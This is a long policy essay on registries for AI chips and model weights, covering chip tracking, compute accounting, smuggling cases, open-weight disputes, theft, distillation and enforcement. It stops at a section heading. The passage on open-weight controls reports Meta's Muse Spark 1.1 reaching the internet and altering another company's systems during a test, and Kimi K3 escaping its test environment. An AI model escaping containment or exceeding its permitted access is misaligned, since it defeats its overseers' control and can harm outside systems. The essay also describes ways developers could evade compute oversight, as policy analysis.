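Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip register among other measures, though they disagree with one another about which measures are desirable. In a simple version, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report when it sold, moved or scrapped the chip. Officials could then add up each company's chips, and inspectors could check the serial numbers of installed chips against the register.

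No government appears to keep a register like this, but the United States collects some of the information it would contain through export controls. The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters don't need the licence if the recipient has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report the transaction. Officials will therefore learn about many chips going to those five countries, but not about chips that American developers install in the United States.

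### Checking where a chip is

Software can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to messages. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 2 milliseconds of messaging it, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so a fast one proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply doesn't reveal the chip's location, because the smuggler could have delayed it. The chip must also sign the reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

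Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool combines this kind of timing with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool was largely optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to show which side of the strait between Singapore and Malaysia a chip is on.

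The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported or moved within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

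The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's own attestation or a location signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Commerce could choose any of the three, though an attestation is much weaker evidence than the other two. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. The objection is sound because an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand.

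The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia's decision to impose its own tool makes his account easier to believe. In November 2026 lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill. It would not help officials count the chips that developers hold in the United States.

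### Who is using the chips

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still be training an undeclared model for someone else. A know-your-customer check would require a compute provider, a company that owns or rents out chips, to identify its customers and their owners. The provider could also report any customer that used enough compute to train a frontier model.

The closest American duty comes from another part of the November rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export controls. To know whether it needs a licence, a data centre must find out who owns its customers. But the requirement depends on the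 customer's nationality, so an American start-up could rent 20,000 chips and train an undeclared model without triggering it.

Reports of large training runs would fill some of this gap. The European notices, and the American ones under the 2023 order, came from developers. Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting reports from cloud providers as well, which would give officials two separate accounts of the same run. The provider would know how many chips the customer used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the compute, but usually wouldn't know what the customer had trained.

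### Logs on the chips themselves

Yonadav Shavit, who worked with Choi on proving training data, proposed a way to check the use of chips directly in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) Training software splits a large model's weights into pieces, called shards, and puts one on each chip. The scheme works as follows:

1. From time to time, the chip's built-in software computes a hash of its shard and stores it.
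2. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs.
3. The owner hands over the records of the training run that produced each hash.
4. The inspector repeats part of the run to confirm that it leads to those weights.

A hash that matches no declared run would point to undeclared training. The inspector doesn't need to monitor the chips while they're in use, and the stored hashes don't reveal the weights.

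The fewer chips a training run uses, the more logs an inspector has to read to find it. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP occupied 8,000 chips for a year in a country that had a million. An inspector would need to read about 375 randomly chosen logs for a 95% chance of finding one from that run. If chips became four times as fast and better methods halved the compute needed for the same abilities, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in a year, and the inspector would need to read about 3,000 logs.

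The scheme is still a research proposal. Its main technical difficulty is that an owner could replace the logging software, so each chip would have to prove what software it was running. Inspectors would also need a complete list of chips to sample from, because they could not select a chip that was missing from the list.

### A worked reconciliation

Even without logs, officials could compare a company's total capacity with its declared training. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they average 40% of that speed over the year. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

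capacity = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

capacity = 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

If the company's declared training runs add up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the remaining 1.0 × 10^26 is just enough for one undeclared run at the American threshold. It would also be enough to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro ten times.

The result depends heavily on utilisation, which officials would have to estimate or take from the company:

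| Average utilisation | Yearly capacity (FLOP) | Left after declared runs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

At 30% utilisation, no undeclared run above the threshold is possible. A company hiding such a run would therefore claim low utilisation. Electricity records offer a partial check on that claim, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones.

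A large remainder doesn't prove wrongdoing, because the company may have used the computing power for small experiments or to answer customers' requests. The second explanation is easy to check roughly. A model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters takes about 10^11 operations per token, so 10^26 FLOP would produce about 10^15 tokens. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the real number would be lower, but a company that gave this explanation should still have bills or usage logs for hundreds of trillions of tokens.

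### What the model registry would have to record

For this comparison, the registry would need several facts about each model:

- all compute spent on it, including post-training, failed runs and generated training data
- the dates on which training began and ended
- the type and number of chips, where they were and who owned them
- the numerical precision used, because many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers

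The company would also have to report models it never released, and the total compute it used for experiments and for serving customers. Both registers would need the same identifier for each company and its parent. Otherwise one subsidiary could own the chips while another declared the models.

The design by McKernon and colleagues leaves out the training dates, the locations and the unreleased models. Its 10% margin of error on compute is good enough, however, because the remainder in the example would still be between 0.85 and 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. With the 30% margin that the European Commission accepts, the remainder could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP, which is too wide a range to tell whether the company could have trained another model above the threshold.

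### Megaspeed and the missing chips

These calculations assume that somebody knows how many chips a company has. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how that assumption can fail. It bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. American officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China in breach of export controls. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

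The investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026). Evidently, a manufacturer's ban doesn't bind everyone who resells its products.

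Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. At the speed and utilisation in the worked example, the 50,000 missing chips could do 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for six training runs at the American threshold.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but not how many it had found there. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has said that Nvidia counted every one. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also wasn't an independent auditor, because it had an interest in selling the chips.

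Later that month, reporters found a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, among its most powerful products, at a data centre in China linked to Alice Huang, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg traced one rack to the hardware maker Gigabyte Technology, as Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. Supply records can therefore help trace where equipment came from, but in this case journalists did the tracing after the equipment had arrived.

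The US government added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Megaspeed has announced its own inventory audit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies can handle such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

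Officials could act on the figure of 50,000 missing chips, and counting model weights could not have given them a figure like it. But investigators took more than a year to reach it, and the public still can't tell whether the final count was right. With a register, Megaspeed would have had to account for each chip by serial number whenever it bought, moved or stored them. Customs officers could also have stopped the later imports if they had been able to look up who was allowed to receive the chips.

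Estimates of total smuggling are even less certain. Two people who know Alice Huang say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, but it is unclear how many passed through Megaspeed. Analysts put the total for all smugglers at up to 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

In a related case, officials could have suspected smuggling earlier by comparing a server order with the buyer's power supply. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of them, which Grunewald says would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts.

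Much of Megaspeed's known business would have passed a location check, though. Renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time, as long as the chips' owner wasn't Chinese. A chip register would have listed those machines in the right place with the right owner, and only customer records would have shown that Alibaba was using them.

### What the count would miss

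Records of computing power reveal large training runs much better than they reveal stolen models. A thief could run a model with a trillion parameters on about 25 older chips, roughly 0.1% of the 20,000 in the example. If officials estimated that those 20,000 chips were running at 40% utilisation when the true figure was 42%, they would miss as much work as 1,000 chips do at the estimated rate. Sastry and colleagues also think it is extremely difficult to find the computers running individual copies, and conclude that rules on using models must be combined with rules on developing them. Chip records might expose an unregistered copy that served millions of people, but not one that a small group used for cyberattacks.

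Reinforcement learning makes the accounts easier to falsify. The model spends much of this stage generating answers, which looks much like serving customers, so a company could record the training as customer use. Customer bills would also help expose this. The training total wouldn't include extra compute that a company used for each answer.

Distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's answers, is harder to detect in these records. The student may need little compute, and the work of generating the teacher's answers appears in another company's records as ordinary customer use. To connect the two, officials would need to know who bought the answers and what they did with them.

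A developer could also rent from ten providers and do 10^25 FLOP at each, so that none of them saw a run near the American threshold. An authority could add up the parts if the providers all reported the customer under one name, but a determined developer would use shell companies. Pre-training is hard to split this way because it requires a constant exchange of data. Reinforcement learning is easier to split, since separate sites can generate answers and send them to a central one.

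Sastry and colleagues accept that specialised models can be dangerous with little compute, and that controls give countries a reason to develop their own chips. Huawei's Ascend chips can already train derivatives of the DeepSeek-V4 models, and a register built on Nvidia's sales records would not include those chips. To protect people's privacy, Sastry and colleagues also want to leave small-scale computing out of any scheme. This limit is sensible even though some dangerous work would fall below it, because monitoring every rented chip would expose a great deal of private activity and catch very little of that work.

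### How compute thresholds age

A fixed threshold for computing power becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As developers buy more chips, more models exceed it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers build models below the threshold with abilities that once required exceeding it.

A single threshold cannot track both a dangerous ability and the largest training runs. At the rate of improvement that McKernon and colleagues cite, a threshold that tracked a dangerous ability would have to fall to about a seventh of its original level in two years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew at the same rate, a threshold that tracked them would have to rise about sixfold over the same two years.

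Defenders of compute records reply that better methods help large developers too, so the companies with the most chips should still build the most capable models and would usually reach a dangerous ability first. At the same rate of improvement, a developer with a tenth of the compute would reach it about 28 months later. Officials could use that time to test the leading model and prepare defences. This is a good argument for registering the largest runs, but registration gives no protection once the ability takes little compute to reach, and distillation or theft could shorten the delay to almost nothing.

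A better design would separate the two purposes. The authority could require registration for each year's largest training runs and revise the threshold annually. It could use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which smaller models also had to be registered. The chip register wouldn't need a threshold for training runs, but it would need a rule on which chips to include, which officials would have to update as chips improved.

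A register started now could still cover most AI computing power, because chip sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI's figure amounts to a doubling about every nine months. If that continued, after 18 months a register of only newly sold chips would cover about three quarters of all the AI computing power ever sold. Officials could begin with the manufacturers' sales records and use inspections to add the older chips, starting with the largest data centres.

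## What happens to a registry when weights are published, stolen or imitated?

A registry can no longer track weights once the developer publishes them or someone steals a copy. When a rival trains a similar model on the original's answers, there is no copied file to track. The registry entry is still useful in all three cases, but for different purposes.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the registry's list of custodians is out of date within minutes. Users can also fine-tune away the model's safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

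Other parts of the entry keep some value. Anyone who downloads the file can check it against the registered hash. Someone who finds a flaw knows which developer to tell, although the developer can only publish a warning and a corrected version, which users are free to ignore. The entry should also record the date of publication, because having a copy after that date is not evidence of theft.

Many of these entries would be for Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes open-weight models as a category China currently dominates, and an American authority has little power over a developer in Beijing. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the Chinese approach of giving the weights away and selling the products around them to Huawei's approach in telecoms. If that is right, these developers still have foreign business to lose, and a government could make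 registration a condition of selling paid services, though it could not use that condition to control the free copies.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia organised an open letter against them, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face were among the signatories. OpenAI and Google abstained at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

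The signatories admit that developers can't control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. Their best argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so the people protecting a hospital's network, for example, need models of similar ability that they can study and adapt on their own machines. They add that closed models can fail or leak in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that businesses can pick a cheap model suited to the job and avoid depending on one supplier.

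Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop the people he worries about, such as terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

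Amodei disagreed with the signatories about who gains from wide access. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deliver even in the best case. The signatories' argument is much stronger for software, because defenders who find a flaw can often release a fix within days. Neither side has shown whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a particular model, which is a reason to test it before release, as Amodei proposes.

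Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic's proposals would in practice take away whatever makes open models good. He also warns that American restrictions would leave the rest of the world building on foreign models. That risk is serious if the restrictions cover open models as a class, but much smaller if they only require a developer to register and test a model before publishing it.

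### A federal review without open models

The US government's voluntary review doesn't apply such a rule. Officials showed AI companies the review's framework at a White House meeting on 4 August 2026, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption for open models the next day. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models", 2026) reported that the government wants developers to submit closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking and cyber-defence abilities up to 30 days before release, and that it might review open-weight models later if their abilities jump.

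Outsiders can't check where the line falls. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The exemption gets the timing backwards because a developer can still fix a hosted model after release, while finding a problem in an open-weight model is useful only before publication.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a security test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the closed version more strictly than the open one, which nobody can withdraw once its weights are published.

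Officials can test an open model both with and without its safeguards. If the model can't do anything very dangerous without them, it matters much less that someone will remove them. This answers the common objection that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can watch for this and refuse.

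### Where controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that most users have to pass through and where a government can intervene. The published file is no longer one, so the controls would have to apply to something people need in order to find or run the model.

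Amodei favors controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China can make only a limited number of its own chips, so he expects these controls to hold back the training of models that American law can't reach. They act before a model is trained, so they do nothing about weights already in circulation. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) doubts that export controls can still determine which country leads in AI. That may well be true, but delaying a dangerous model can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

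MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment and to enforce the ban through the services that distribute and run models. He says that people looking for a banned model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This claim is too strong, because people can pass files directly to one another, and a couple of dozen older chips can run a model with a trillion parameters. But most businesses wouldn't go to that trouble for a banned model.

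Amodei would object that businesses aren't the danger, and he is mostly right about deliberate attacks. But accidents can happen at ordinary companies too, when an agent breaks out of the system it is supposed to stay in. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped its test environment, though it didn't intrude on anyone else's systems. A ban that reached only law-abiding users would still prevent some of these accidents.

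### Who registers a modified model?

A published model can have thousands of derivatives, and its developer may not know about any of them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the AI Act doesn't address who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, therefore, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute counts as a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider only has to document its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

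Suppose a software company fine-tunes DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens and sells the result in Europe. With the usual formula for training compute:

modification = 6 × 49 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

one third of the original = 9.7 × 10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The company has used less than 1% of the amount that would make it a provider of the model.

The answer could change if DeepSeek had kept its figures secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fixed thresholds for modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original belongs to the most advanced class and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The first is almost the same as the real figure for V4-Pro. The second is a hundred times lower, and the company would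 pass it after about 113 billion tokens. Modifiers wouldn't need these fixed thresholds if a registry published each model's training compute.

A compute test also misses the changes that matter most for safety. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training, so someone who did it would never become a provider under this rule. The test can also miss a long series of changes. If four companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, and each counted only its own work, none would be a provider, even though the final model would have been trained with more than twice the original compute.

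A registry could collect less information from more people. Anyone offering a derivative model to the public on a large scale could file the parent model's name, their own name, and whether they had changed the safeguards, which would take a few minutes. Hobbyists and companies adapting a model for their own staff could be exempt.

European law also exempts developers who publish their weights from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, provided the licence is free and open, the architecture is public, and they don't charge for the model. The exemption doesn't cover the most advanced class of models. Developers of smaller models therefore don't have to keep the documents in which they might have recorded a hash and any parent model. Anyone can compute a hash from a public file, so the main loss is the record of the parent model, although the public summary of training data also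 covers earlier models.

### Stolen weights

The best-documented losses of weights so far are leaks of copies that developers had shared. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already passing the files directly to one another, so there was no central site to shut down.

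In January 2024 a model called Miqu-70B appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model.

**Prompt reporting** helps most while the theft is still going on or before the thief has passed the file on. The custodian can cut the connection, other custodians can look for the same intruder, and public hosts can watch for the file. In the LLaMA case, a report on the day of the leak might have slowed the spread, but it couldn't have recovered the copies on thousands of private machines. The American state laws now in force wouldn't have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

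**A registered hash** would have identified the LLaMA files exactly, but not the compressed Miqu.

A kinship test can work on the compressed copy, but the one that matched Miqu to Llama 2 showed only that Miqu descends from Meta's published model, as many other models do. To show that the file was Mistral's, an investigator would have needed either Mistral's own weights for comparison or the watermark.

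The list of custodians could have narrowed the search to Mistral's early customers. For LLaMA, the list would have included every approved researcher, and since they all had the same file, it couldn't have shown who leaked it. Planting a different mark in each copy might have identified the leaker.

A registry is more useful for investigating leaks than for stopping espionage. None of these tools would reveal a thief who keeps the weights offline and never publishes them, as a state's intelligence service probably would. The registry might then help only years later, if investigators seized a disk or a former employee talked. Investigators could use it to confirm that the file was an unpublished model and to find out who was supposed to have it.

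### Imitated models

A rival that distills a model trains on its outputs and never has the weights file, so the custody records remain intact. American developers have complained more loudly about distillation than about theft. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Masnick reports that in June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that another Chinese company, Alibaba, had carried out the "largest known distillation attack" on it.

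DeepSeek gave a partial reply in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its corpus contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This is plausible, because such text is common on the web, and training on it would leave some of the same traces in a model as deliberate copying. The reply doesn't address Anthropic's later charge, which is based on records of accounts and requests.

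On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions amid claims that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick doubts the claims because Fable had barely been available. It had been on sale for about three and a half weeks by the time of Bessent's threat, allowing for its withdrawal in June. That is far too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but it might be long enough to collect Fable's answers for a final round of fine-tuning, so the dates weaken the accusation without disproving it.

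People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong at all. Masnick calls it a form of learning, and notes that Anthropic itself trained on other people's work and paid a large settlement over pirated books. The July letter defends distillation as a common technique, but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" need targeted rules. Amodei agrees that they do. The training method is the same whether or not the model's answers were obtained lawfully, so a law would have to depend on how someone got them, for example by using false identities or breaking a contract.

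A model registry can't supply that evidence. Its entry for the student could list the teacher only if the student's developer volunteered that information. Compute records wouldn't help much either, because generating the exchanges takes little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, a model of V4-Pro's size could generate all of them in one day on about 90 modern chips.

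The useful evidence of distillation is in the customer records of the teacher model's developer. The campaign's sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which is normal for a programmer. The campaign becomes visible only when somebody notices that the accounts share payment details, network addresses or a pattern of questions. A distiller can also spread its accounts over several developers, so each sees only part of the campaign.

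### Sharing warnings about attacks

Developers could compare notes, but competitors who exchange information and agree on a joint response may break antitrust law. A bill of 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would create an exemption. Senator Adam Schiff's office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) sets out two things it would allow companies to do:

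- share information in good faith, solely to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk
- agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if they first give written notice

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption. Developers could share information through government bodies such as the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, or through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The bill follows a 2015 cybersecurity law that has a similar exemption. Google endorsed the bill, as did Encode AI, which gave a foreign adversary's theft of a frontier model as an example of what developers need to discuss.

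Sharing account details could lead to much earlier detection of a campaign like the one Anthropic described. The part about delaying releases is riskier because the largest developers could cite "security" to hold back a cheaper competitor. The written notice and the Attorney General's power are sensible checks on that. But the exemption only permits sharing, so a company that would rather hide a theft could still say nothing. The bill would therefore complement a duty to report but couldn't replace one.

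### Duties for hosts, compute providers and large users

When the developer has lost control of a model, or never had any over the imitation, other companies may still be able to act. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. The duties could look like this:

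| Who | Published model | Stolen model | Imitated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public host of weights | Ask uploaders to name the parent model; remove banned models | Compare uploads with reported thefts | Little |
| Compute provider | Identify large customers | Cut off a customer shown to be running the model | Little |
| Company offering a model to many people | Register the version it runs and a contact who can switch it off | Show where its copy came from | Declare the models whose answers it trained on |
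| Developer selling access to its own model | None | None | Identify heavy users, look for linked accounts and warn others |

The duty to check for stolen models suits public hosts particularly well, because a host already has the uploaded file and can run the reliable comparison of weights that an outside investigator often can't. The developer would only have to give the host a hash and a fingerprint, not another copy of the stolen model. Uploaders could lie about a model's parent, but the host could check some of their claims the same way.

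Compute providers usually can't see which model a customer is running, so they can do less. It makes more sense to require them to identify their large customers and to act when an authority brings evidence. A company serving a model to millions of people can reasonably do more, because it chose the model and can replace it.

These duties would affect most businesses and ordinary users in countries that adopted them. They wouldn't affect someone running a copy on their own chips, or a host in a country that ignored the request. MacCarthy identifies offshore services as the real weakness in enforcement.

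## What would make a registry enforceable?

A registry is enforceable if officials are likely to catch a developer who breaks its rules, and if the penalty then costs the developer more than it gained. That takes seven things:

1. a trigger that a developer can't avoid by relabelling a model
2. an identifier bound to the weights
3. a named custodian for every copy
4. a duty to report transfers and losses
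5. independent checks of the entries
6. third parties that must refuse unregistered models
7. sanctions large enough to matter

### A trigger that survives relabelling

If the trigger for registration is loosely defined, a developer can keep a model off the register by calling a new model an update, or a finished one a research prototype. It can also split the training between subsidiaries. If one uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither reaches a threshold of 10^26, even though the model took 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

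The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* handles this fairly well. It adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run's total. It also defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which should cover two subsidiaries of one parent.

Revenue tests are easier to avoid than compute tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment defined large frontier developers by revenue instead of compute. A well-funded company can stay below the $500 million revenue threshold if it has sold little so far or uses its best model only internally. A better trigger for registration would be the start of any training expected to take a model past the compute threshold, counting the compute used by all affiliates.

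### Identifiers, custodians and losses

Without an identifier, a developer could register one model and run another under the same name. Each registered version needs a hash to recognise exact copies and a fingerprint to recognise altered ones. Developers save new versions constantly, so a full entry for each would be impractical. Instead, a developer could combine the hashes of each day's saved versions in a Merkle tree and file only the root. A version would need its own entry once anyone outside its training team began using it.

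The registry must name a custodian for every copy so that officials know where to send an order. The sender of a copy should remain responsible for it until the recipient confirms in the registry that it has arrived. If both sides must report each transfer, one that only one side reports will stand out, but only an inspection can reveal the extra copy if neither reports it.

When a custodian reports a loss, others can look for the same intruder. New York has weakened its reporting requirement. An earlier list of reportable incidents, described by the National Law Review, included the theft, inadvertent release or escape of weights, but the final text covers unauthorised access and theft only if somebody dies or is hurt. A registry should require custodians to report a suspected loss within days, and should penalise those who hide one much more heavily than those who report it promptly.

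### Aircraft, firearms and pathogens

The US aircraft registry lists about 300,000 civil aircraft and their owners. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs it, estimated that up to a third of the records were inaccurate and made every owner register again. *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse*, a 2020 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the agency generally accepted what applicants certified without verifying who they were or what they owned. A GAO official told Federal News Network about a broker who forged signatures on bills of sale and registered 22 aircraft in his own name. Four years after the audit, 12 of its 15 recommendations were still open, according to GAO.

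A model registry should give registrations expiry dates, as the Federal Aviation Administration did for aircraft in 2010, so that outdated entries are removed. Anyone at an airport can also read an aircraft's tail number and look it up, but model weights can't carry a visible number like that. Someone checking a model needs the file, or hardware that can prove which file is running.

US federal law forbids a central registry of ordinary guns, so each dealer keeps its own sales records, and federal agents can normally make only one routine inspection of a dealer each year. To trace a gun, agents ask the manufacturer who received the gun with that serial number, then follow the chain of sales to the first retail buyer. In most states a private resale leaves no record, so the trail often ends there. People can also file off the serial number or build a gun from unmarked parts. In 2021 American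 police reported about 20,000 suspected "ghost guns", ten times as many as in 2016. Stolen model weights pose the same problem if the thief has rounded off their values. The chain of private records is still worth copying, since it lets officials trace an item without holding a complete list of owners.

The Federal Select Agent Program is the closest precedent, because it checks the known holders of pathogens and their staff and doesn't try to count organisms that can multiply. Two federal agencies, one for human health and one for animals and plants, carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and the program denied 18 people access that year (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

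Evasion and error are easier to see with pathogens and toxins than with aircraft. In 2018, according to official figures published by the activist group Judicial Watch, registered laboratories reported eight losses, none of which the FBI considered criminal. Unregistered laboratories submitted 127 of that year's 193 reports of accidental exposures and releases. Since 2003, officials have recorded at least 100 discoveries of listed pathogens or toxins in places not registered to hold them. In 2014, for example, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington.

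AI developers probably have forgotten copies of model weights on old drives and in backups. A new registry should give them a few months to search their storage and declare or delete any copies they find without penalty. It should also require anyone who comes across a controlled file to report it.

In 2025, though, the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final inspection report. That is fast enough for improving a laboratory's locks, but a thief with a fast internet connection can copy a frontier model in an afternoon. Inspections can therefore help make custodians follow the rules, but custodians need their own alarms to detect a theft.

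### Inspectors already inside the companies

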